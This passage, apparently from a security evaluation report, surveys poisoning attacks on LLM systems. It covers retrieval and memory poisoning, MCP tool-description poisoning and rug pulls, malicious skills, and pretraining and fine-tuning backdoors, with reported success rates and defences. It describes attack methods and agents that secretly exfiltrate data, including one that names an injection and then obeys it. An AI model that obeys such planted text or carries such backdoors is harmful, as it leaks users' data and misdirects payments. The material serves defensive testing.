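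Retrieving more documents helped somewhat. When the system retrieved fifteen passages and the attacker could still plant only five, accuracy against one attacker model rose from 65% to 74% on Natural Questions and from 56% to 89% on TriviaQA. Both scores remained below the accuracy with uncompromised documents.

### Whether a search finds the hostile text

Many earlier tests of indirect prompt injection did not check whether the system would retrieve the hostile text. For example, the user would ask about the latest email, and the testers would make the hostile email the latest. Chang and colleagues tested natural queries on 11 standard document collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents and covered areas including finance, medicine and fact-checking. They sampled 100 queries from each collection and, for each query, planted one hostile text that ordered the model to answer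 "Yes" whatever the question. The search never ranked this text among the top five results.

That result applies to instructions unrelated to the query's subject, not to false statements about that subject, which Zou and colleagues' search often returned. An instruction hidden in an invoice is also more likely to be retrieved than the text in this test, because the invoice itself is relevant to the query.

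Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix solely to raise the text's similarity to the query. In each of 30 rounds, their program drew 5,000 random prefixes, scored them with the embedding model, and made the tokens in the best fifth more likely in the next draw. The search cost about $0.21 per query with commercial embedding models from OpenAI or Voyage AI. Prefixes of five to ten tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval on seven collections. On the harder collections, such as MS MARCO, about 15 tokens typically brought the retrieval rate above 80%. PoisonedRAG's method of repeating the question did worse, reaching about 20% on one collection of arguments.

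The size of the collection had no visible effect on the attack's success. The attack failed more often where the honest documents closely matched the query. In a medical collection, the fifth-best honest document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the query, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, that average was about 0.75 for the queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A forged paper contract would thus compete with more close matches in a company with a dozen paper contracts than in a company with one.

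The attacker needs to guess what users will ask, but not word for word. Rewording the queries cut retrieval by less than 10% on most collections. The attacker also needs access to the right embedding model or a good guess at it. A prefix fitted to a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family worked on OpenAI's embedding model only 10% of the time.

Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or hybrid search, which combines embeddings with another method, often keyword matching. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that hybrid search cut the retrieval of its poisoned documents from 38% to 0%. This is encouraging, but success against one attack is weak evidence that hybrid search would stop others. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that rerankers also help, but not enough to stop poisoning.

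### What honest documents do to a model

Retrieval can lead to harmful answers even when no attacker is involved. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) ran what was in effect a control experiment, with unpoisoned documents. They put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first alone and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and had another model judge the answers. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently when given documents.

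Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of documents contained a harmful answer to the question. When Llama-3-8B had only safe documents, it still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, and these made up more than four fifths of all its unsafe answers with retrieval. An and colleagues read a sample and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources, but they did not establish the mechanism.

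The models are old now, and the user in this study wanted the harmful answer, unlike the employee who asks for an invoice to be paid. The study still shows that a poisoning test needs a baseline in which the same model reads honest documents. If Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 12% of the time after testers planted a document, the attack would seem to add 11.7 percentage points to the 0.3% rate for the model alone. It would add only 2.8 points to the 9.2% rate for the model reading honest documents. For the invoice assistant, the matching baseline is how often it overpays when every contract is genuine.

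Retrieval can also prevent harm. An and colleagues found that hostile user prompts that broke a model's safeguards without documents failed once retrieval was switched on. Testers who leave retrieval off can therefore miss harms that it causes and report others that it prevents.

### Memory as a store the agent writes

An agent's memory works much like a document collection, except that the agent, or a program that watches it, writes the entries. An outsider who wants to poison it must first get something written down, which adds a factor:

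P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(used, given retrieved).

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each factor separately. The attacker controls one document that the user shows to the assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory or take part in later conversations. The attacker uses the document to try to plant a false memory about the user, for instance that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. The experiments used 700 pairs, each made up of one document and one false memory. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code.

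The table shows the results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions. In this version of the test, a separate program selected what to save to memory. The last row of each half is the product of the three rates.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 46.5% | 5.5% |
| Retrieved in a related later task | 96% | 94% |
| Used once retrieved | 79% | 60% |
| All three, related task | 35% | 3% |
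| Retrieved in an unrelated later task | 13% | 14% |
| Used once retrieved | 13% | 6% |
| All three, unrelated task | 0.8% | 0.05% |

When the models wrote their own memories instead, GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5%. Claude was well protected at the first step but poorly protected at the last, and a single overall rate would not show this difference. Another reason to test the steps separately, according to Pulipaka and colleagues, is that Claude stored so few false memories that testing the whole chain would have left almost nothing to measure at the later steps.

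These figures suggest that a hostile page mostly affects later tasks on the same subject, but its reach depends on what it plants. A rule about all outgoing email would affect more tasks than a false price for paper, which matters only when somebody buys paper. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested an attack called BCC exfiltration, named after the email field for hidden copies, on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack worked in 12 of 15 trials when a user started the later task and in 9 of 15 when the task ran on a schedule. Each time, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to look for a problem.

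*ZoneClaw*'s agent stored the hostile content in every trial in six of eight settings, far more often than Claude did in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different attack texts and surrounding software. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. A model's low rate in one product is therefore weak evidence of its rate in another.

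*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems using the same model. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked through sequences of tasks from AgentDojo's four simulated environments. The attacker only added text to a single tool result in the first session. Four of the systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs or more. The agent then pursued the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and in 9% to 46% after the researchers used a second model to refine the text. In a run the researchers inspected, one system, Graphiti, kept an exact copy of the attack, but its search returned short facts that didn't include it.

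When the sequences mixed all four environments, the attack also reached tasks outside the environment it targeted in four of the five systems, though less often than tasks within it. For example, text planted through a banking task could affect a later travel booking. The attack could also spread, because if the agent retrieves the hostile entry and acts on it, the record of that action goes into memory too. Deleting the original entry may therefore not end the attack.

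The attack was less effective when the memory was fuller. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, it succeeded in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, depending on the system. In the system with the 5.3% rate, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one success. Testing with an empty memory will probably overstate the rate per task for an assistant that has been in use for a year. However, a company that looks only at the rate per task may underestimate the danger over that year.

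The attacker can also be another user. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), someone with ordinary access to a shared agent uses only queries to plant records that later mislead other users. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports success rates above 95% for planting the records and above 70% for the attack itself. It adds that later researchers called the test conditions idealised. A later section describes a memory attack on a deployed system that researchers reported in July 2026.

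### When a test may skip retrieval

The simplest way to test a hostile document is to paste it into the model's input. This measures the probability of harm once the document is retrieved, but it assumes that retrieval is certain. In Chang and colleagues' 11 collections, the bare instructions were never retrieved, so any success in such a test would have overstated the risk.

The shortcut can also understate the risk. Chang and colleagues attacked an email assistant using ten common questions about the mailbox of an employee of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. In one version, the hostile text was already in the input. In the other, the text carried the prefix described above, and a search had to find it.

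| Goal and system | Already in the input | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Spread a hostile email, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 46% |
| Run a hostile program, GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 26% |
| Run a hostile program, several GPT-4o agents | 58% | 72% |

The search found the hostile email every time in all three rows, so missed retrieval cannot explain the differences. The prefix or the legitimate emails around the text may have changed how the models reacted to it. With only ten questions, the figures are rough, and the gap in the last row could be chance. But the text that gets through a search differs from what testers usually paste in, and a fair comparison would use the same wording in both versions.

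Skipping retrieval is reasonable when the real system would give the model the document or memory without a search. A user may upload the document or ask for it by name. Some assistants put every stored memory into the model's input, as Pulipaka and colleagues describe for ChatGPT. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) tests agents that read their memory store at the start of every conversation, so a poisoned entry is always present. Testers can also skip retrieval to study the later steps, as Pulipaka and colleagues did, provided they report the result as conditional on the poisoned content being retrieved.

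For the invoice assistant, how testers should deliver a hostile document depends on its type. If the employee attaches the October invoice to the request, the testers can place a hostile invoice straight into the input. A forged contract has to come through the search, where it competes with the genuine one. The search may well return both, and the assistant could then notice that the prices differ, which it couldn't do if the testers pasted in only the forgery.

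## Experiments with compromised tool metadata and skills

A tool's description is usually in the model's input from the start, whereas a hostile document has to come up in a search before it can do harm. When the invoice assistant connects to an MCP server, the server returns the metadata of every tool it offers, and the assistant's software copies that metadata into the model's input before the employee has asked for anything. The metadata includes an input schema for each tool, which may give each parameter its own description and default value. According to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), the protocol does not limit a description's length or content.

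The model reads all the tool descriptions together, including those of tools it will never call. If the operator of the supplier-record tool adds a false rule about payments to that tool's description, the model may apply the rule when it makes a payment, even though the payment tool's own description is genuine. The supplier-record tool doesn't have to run, so a log of its calls would show nothing unusual.

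A default is the value a tool uses when the model leaves a parameter out. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example with no attacker. If an agent asks version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server to create a code repository and gives only a name, the repository is public. With version 1.4, the same request creates a private one. A hostile update could change the default from private to public, and the agent's request would look the same.

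### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | Example in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Overstating what a tool can do, so that the model chooses it | A second record tool promises faster and officially approved results |
| Distorting how the model reads results | The record tool's description says that the status "verified" includes a manager's approval |
| Steering parameters to unsafe values | A false rule changes the account number in the payment call |
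| Changing metadata after approval | The record tool asks for a supplier's name in March and for the whole contract in April |

The first three attacks depend on the metadata's content and the last on when it changes, so an attacker can combine them. Success also depends on which metadata field the attacker uses. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools that web pages offer to agents. On average across three models, agents called the malicious tool 39% of the time when the attack used a plausible tool name, 13% when it used a misleading title, and 6% when it used a false hint that the tool only reads data. The agents still completed the user's task more than 80% of the time under each attack.

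### Steering parameters

The name "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The company attacked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, by connecting it to a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool also had a parameter for a note, and its description contained an instruction to fill the note with the contents of private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a configuration file and a private login key and sent both to the server. Cursor had shown the user a dialog to confirm the call, but the dialog omitted part of the input, including the key.

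In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a hostile server with the addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient, and its replies did not mention the change. Only the trusted tool had to run for the attack to work. Both experiments were demonstrations on one product, so they don't give a success rate.

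In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that use a poisoned tool. They built 1,348 test cases from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers, drafting the cases with language models and checking each one by hand. In every case, the model received one server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and an ordinary request. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model proposed a call to a genuine tool that would carry out the attacker's goal, and as failed if the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself.

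Across 20 model settings, the average ASR was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that tried to change a parameter in a call the user wanted succeeded most often, at 46.7%. Attacks that tried to make the model call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time if the user had asked for what the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% otherwise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed parameter is harder to notice because the call itself matches the user's request. For example, when an employee asks for a payment, the model still makes one, but to the wrong account.

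Models rarely recognised the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model did what the user had asked instead.

Wang and colleagues also moved attack texts from an older benchmark for tool outputs into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8B, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written specifically for tool descriptions. The older texts contained a command but no condition for when to apply it. However, Sakib and colleagues, whose experiment is described in an earlier section, found identical texts that worked in both places and were sometimes far more effective in the description. A tester should therefore write attacks for each place and not treat the failure of a borrowed text as evidence of safety.

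### Getting chosen and changing the results

When two tools can do the same job, the agent's choice depends largely on their metadata. In *ToolTweak* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary tool provider who repeatedly rewrites a tool's name and description and counts how often an agent picks it. The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) cannot query the target agent, so they refine the description by testing it on a substitute.

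*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., NDSS security conference, February 2026) gave a Qwen2.5 model a choice between Google Search and a hostile search tool whose description stressed fast responses. The model picked the hostile tool for all 30 queries. The researchers then automated the rewriting of tool descriptions and tested it on 18 tools and four models. In most combinations, the agent chose the rewritten version more than half the time. Llama 3.1 often stayed near 50%, mainly because it tended to call whichever tool came first in the list. Shuffling the tool order would control for this in repeat experiments.

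A hostile tool can also get an agent to call it by being presented as a helper for a genuine tool. One genuine tool in the study searched for financial news by stock ticker. The researchers added a tool described as converting company names into tickers, and the agent called it first, even though the underlying model could already supply the tickers. A helper can change the request if it runs before the genuine tool, or the answer if it runs afterwards. For example, a tool described as a validator of financial data raised stock prices by 10%. Helpers can also steal data through their parameters. For instance, one described as a location checker took the user's current address as input.

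Li, Cui and colleagues built a program that creates such hostile helpers automatically and ran it with GPT-4o against 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. They chose these tools from 281, partly because they were free and easy to set up. The agent called a hostile helper alongside 50 of the 66 tools. The helpers obtained data from the context of 48 tools and corrupted the input or output of 45.

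A tool entered these counts if the attack worked in at least one of five runs. This is a generous rule, because an attack that works 20% of the time would pass it with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

For the LangChain tools in the first count, however, the median rate per tool was 100% when the helper ran before the genuine tool and 60% when it ran after, so most of these attacks succeeded in more than one run.

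The descriptions led the agent to include the helpers in the sequence, but the helpers' own code changed the data. The study therefore does not show how often a false description alone would make an agent misread an unaltered result, such as the "verified" status in the table.

### Results on models from 2026

Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in July 2026. They repeated each scenario in 12 configurations, 11 of them built on agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent had access to an honest server with file and web tools, a hostile server with poisoned metadata, and a folder containing a planted secret. A canary server stood in for the attacker's computer and recorded whatever reached it. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but it varied widely between models.

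| Model | Successful attacks | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 of 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 of 527 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 of 354 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 of 529 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 of 493 | 49.7% |

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A monitor that took such warnings as a sign that the model had resisted the attack would have classed these runs as safe.

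The 22.9% success rate also combines outcomes of different severity. The planted secret reached the canary server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, or 2.8% of all valid runs. In another 487, the agent contacted the server without delivering the secret. The researchers counted most of the rest as successes because the agent sent a call containing the attacker's address. Many of those calls went to dummy tools on the hostile server that could not contact the canary, so 2.8% probably understates how often an attacker could steal the secret.

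Parameter steering was again the most successful category, at 51.9%, though its 208 runs probably came from a single scenario. Invisible characters never worked. The choice of framework mattered less than the choice of model, and nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The Pydantic AI framework had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects a tool whose name duplicates another's, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

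The low attack success rates for the newest Claude models are good evidence that training can help. But they are lower bounds on the worst-case rates, because the researchers used published techniques that the models may have been trained on, and did not tailor the attacks to each model.

### Changes after approval

Even a careful approval covers only the metadata that existed at the time. Invariant Labs called a hostile change after approval a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38* (2026), the server's operator can do this by replacing a description, sending calls to a different computer, adding hostile code behind an unchanged interface, or making small changes that add up over time.

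*SchemaCaps* (2026) tested how deployed client programs react when a server changes a tool's schema in the middle of a session. The tool read files, and the new schema dropped a restriction on which files it could read and added a parameter for a web address. The tool's name and description stayed the same. The researchers could determine the behaviour of six of the eight programs, and none of the six asked for a new approval.

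*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 MCP servers. The public registry that lists the servers does not keep versions of the tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool's parameters changed.

### Skills

A skill is harder to defend than a tool description because the agent is supposed to follow it. Developers can reasonably train an assistant to ignore instructions in an invoice, but an assistant that ignored a skill's instructions couldn't use the skill. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain that the system prompt initially contains only each skill's name, location and short description. The agent opens the full file when it judges that the skill applies.

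The researchers hid harmful instructions in 23 skills and tested coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of these instructions were harmful in any setting, such as one to encrypt the user's files and delete the originals. In single runs, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of these, and agents using GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini carried out 68.3%.

Other instructions were harmful only in some companies. For example, a line in the invoice assistant's month-end skill might send the accounts to an outside address, which could belong to the auditor or to a thief. Schmotz and colleagues resolved such cases by adding a policy to the system prompt that either allowed or forbade the action. Without a policy, the agents followed the ambiguous instructions 41% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. Forbidding the action generally lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. Some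 models were also less likely to perform the action when a policy allowed it than with no policy.

The attack success rate for ambiguous instructions rose from 53.8% to 71.8% when the researchers moved the harmful part into a script that came with the skill. The agent often ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's short description also helped the attacker, raising the average success rate across three models from 26.1% to 43.7% under a policy that forbade the action.

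*Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, 2026) compared a clean skill file with a hostile one on seven open models, asking each model 270 questions it should refuse. With the clean file, a one-line harmless prompt, the models gave forbidden answers 0.5% of the time. With the hostile file, they did so 44.8% of the time. The hostile file was a known kind of jailbreak, a text designed to break a model's safeguards. The researchers did not test the same jailbreak in a user message, so the increase may have little to do with its being in a skill file. The agent also only answered questions and had no tools to misuse.

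Estimates of how many public skills are malicious differ widely. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 from public registries, and a Cisco report that attackers had planted over 800 in a single registry, ClawHub, making up roughly 20% of its contents. A worst-case test doesn't depend on these estimates, because it assumes that the company being tested has installed a malicious skill.

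### A test with clean and altered metadata

In one of the earlier scenarios, the attacker runs the supplier-record server and wants text from another supplier's contract. To test this attack, the company can build a replica of the server that returns the same data and logs every call. The testers put a unique marker in that contract, then give the assistant the same invoice task with three versions of the metadata: the approved description, a harmless rewrite of about the same length, and the hostile version. The harmless rewrite shows how much new wording alone changes the assistant's behaviour.

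The table gives invented results for 100 runs of each version.

| Outcome | Approved | Harmless rewrite | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant calls the record tool | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| Assistant puts the marker into a call | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Marker reaches the server's log | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Assistant pays the invoice correctly | 95 | 94 | 94 |

The hostile description hardly affects the choice of tool, because the assistant calls the record tool anyway. It does affect the parameters, and 31 calls contain the marker. A filter on outgoing data stops nine of them, so the final harm is

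P(harm, hostile metadata) − P(harm, approved metadata) = 22% − 0% = 22 percentage points.

If the testers reported only the 22%, the company would not learn that the model fails more often or that the filter prevents some of the damage. The payments are as accurate as before, so the employee would probably notice nothing.

When an attack adds a second record tool that competes with the first, the main result is which tool the agent chooses. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) compares hostile tools with three kinds of description: an unrelated one, an exact copy of the genuine tool's description, and a version of it with added claims of official approval. The copy is a useful control because it shows how often the agent picks the hostile tool when the descriptions are the same.

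To test a change after approval, testers should have the replica offer the approved metadata first and then switch to altered metadata, once between sessions and once during a session. They record whether the assistant's software detects the change, whether it prompts anyone to approve it, and how much of the new text it displays.

The large benchmarks cover only parts of this design. *MCPTox* evaluates the tool call the model proposes but does not run it. Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls but did not measure how well the agents did the same tasks with clean metadata.

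### What the defences leave open

Pinning the approved version is the obvious defense against changes to tool metadata after approval. The assistant's software stores a hash of the approved metadata, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and blocks the tool or asks for approval again if the hash no longer matches. The hash has to cover everything the model reads. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented a scanner for poisoned tools and later changes, but *SchemaCaps* found that the scanner's pinning hashed only the description, so it missed a change confined to the schema.

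Frequent updates would also produce frequent questions, which users may learn to click through. *SchemaCaps* proposes asking only when an update gives the tool wider powers. The paper acknowledges that a tool with a rewritten description and the same parameters would then get through without a question. A rewritten description is enough to introduce a false rule about payments.

Pinning does not protect against metadata that was already hostile when the company approved it, or against changes in the code behind the tool. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, two releases of a server can treat the same call differently even when their metadata match. *ProbeID* (2026) therefore checks how a tool behaves. In 16 tasks after a simulated rug pull, this check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. However, the responses of seven benign tools also drifted during the study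 while their servers' recorded versions stayed the same, so a behavioural check has to distinguish an attack from a tool whose correct answer changes every day.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a certain key issued the metadata and that nobody has altered it since. It would stop a stranger from tampering with the record tool's description on its way to the company, but it would not stop the tool's maker, or someone who had stolen the maker's key, from signing a malicious description. Manjusha and Emani recommend signing skill files too, but did not test this.

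Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that flags tool descriptions that contain instruction-like wording or encoded text, or are unusually long. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine had good reason to mention another tool. For skills, *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark in which scanners with fixed rules found 21% to 35% of prompt injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors based on language models found up to 98%. These detectors may still misjudge instructions that are harmful at one company but acceptable at another. The model-based judges that Schmotz and colleagues tested caught most of the altered skills, but many of the judges also rejected skills with unusual instructions that the company's policy allowed.

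Another option is to ignore the supplier's description and generate a new one from the tool's code. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that the TRUSTDESC system does this. The company would need access to the code, which it usually doesn't have when the tool runs on an outside firm's server.

It is also unclear who should install these defences. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the program using the tools should review the calls. LangChain said its library should pass the metadata on unchanged, and Microsoft said its documentation already described MCP servers as trusted.

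Permission limits can work even when nobody recognises that a tool description is hostile. If the record tool can receive only a supplier number, and a separate program enforces this, no description can make the assistant send it a contract. The limits have to cover what passes between tools as well as each tool alone, because the email tool in Invariant Labs' second experiment acted within its permissions. An attacker can also still misuse whatever remains permitted. For example, a false rule in the record tool's description could lead the assistant to pay the right supplier twice.

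## Experiments with compromised training data and synthetic data

A scanner or an employee can read a hostile tool description in the model's input, but poisoned training data doesn't appear there. Training on that data has already changed the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by the time the invoice assistant receives a request.

### How a few examples change a model

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the training examples more probable. In the earlier scenario, the company fine-tunes its assistant on 10,000 past invoices, and an attacker has altered 50 of them. Each of the 50 carries a certain reference code and shows the assistant making a large payment without asking a manager. The other 9,950 show correct behaviour and never carry the code. The program tries to minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts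 the examples:

average loss = (9,950 × loss on clean invoices + 50 × loss on altered invoices) / 10,000.

A model can make both losses small by asking a manager when the code is absent and paying immediately when it is present. Training on the clean invoices doesn't penalize the backdoor, because none of them contains the code. Ordinary tests don't contain it either, so the backdoored assistant can score as well as one without a backdoor.

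Poisoned examples can also change a model's general behaviour without a trigger. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to coding and argued that AI should enslave humans. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a partial explanation. They had to add a penalty to the training to make a model misbehave only on the narrow task. The version that misbehaves more broadly reaches a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances.

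A test of bookkeeping skills would probably miss both kinds of change, so testers also have to look for the harmful behaviour itself, with and without the trigger.

### The 250-document study

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, mostly on web text. Researchers used to express the amount of hostile text an attacker could add at this stage as a percentage of the data. This made large models look safer, because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more text for the attacker to supply. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

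In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data was the right measure, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

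The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To detect it, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

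Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about as well with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The gibberish this backdoor produces is only a nuisance. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

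Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, directly tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives later training on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, and the other was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine. The table shows the share of prompts for which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts, measured after all the clean training.

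| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With 32 attempts allowed, the 92.7% is compatible with an average rate as low as 8% per attempt, which is still a serious risk for an agent that runs all day.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, and clean models never produced it.

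Hu and colleagues' attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 in the 250-document study. Poisoning that much data may be possible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a common training set. Some of Hu and colleagues' attacks on their largest model also still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

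### A backdoor that uses tools

An attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning can plant more elaborate behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) describes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an assistant for a particular profession. When a user's question contains certain ordinary words from that field, the agent answers it but also looks up the user's details in its memory and sends them to the attacker in what looks like a search request.

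Zhang and Pei built such backdoors into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, for three groups of users: livestreamers, people who care for Alzheimer's patients, and students of AI. In tests with 1,000 triggered questions per configuration, the agent made the harmful pair of tool calls 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by 0.9%. On 5,000 general questions, the backdoor activated by mistake 0.1% to 1.2% of the time, least often when the trigger required several words.

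Two commercial-style filters and a set of rerankers did not stop the theft, because they inspected the text returned by the attacker's server, which could be a good answer. None of them examined the outgoing request, which contained the stolen details. Zhang and Pei also estimate how much an attacker could collect over a long conversation, but these estimates are upper bounds because they calculated them from the single-turn rates and assumed a cooperative user.

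### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that a batch of training examples can cause bad behavior when mixed with clean data, even if fine-tuning a model on that batch alone causes none. A company that tests a suspicious batch only by fine-tuning a spare model on it could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is safe to add to the rest of its data, on the assumption that clean examples can only dilute its effect.

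In their main experiment, the researchers instructed a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German. It wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The researchers fine-tuned another copy on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture run produced no German, so the extra training time does not explain the result.

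The clean lists seem to work by providing a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name and the task always occur together, so the training cannot separate their effects, and it tends to attribute the German to the task. Once the model has also seen the task without the name and without the trait, the name is the only remaining explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the trait on prompts with the trigger is

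L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they match in everything except the trigger and the trait. The constants a and c represent the pull back towards the original model's behaviour on the task and on the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 matching clean ones. These constants are only illustrative, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72.0% does not confirm the formula. The formula also does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples can work without clean data, as 50,000 did in a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it.

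Adding clean examples also strengthened the effect of compromised training data in other settings. In one batch of training examples, a system prompt asked a model to game the criteria used to grade its work, and the model did so. After training on that batch alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of test questions under the same prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the batch was a fifth of the training data and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7%. In a small image classifier, adding clean examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

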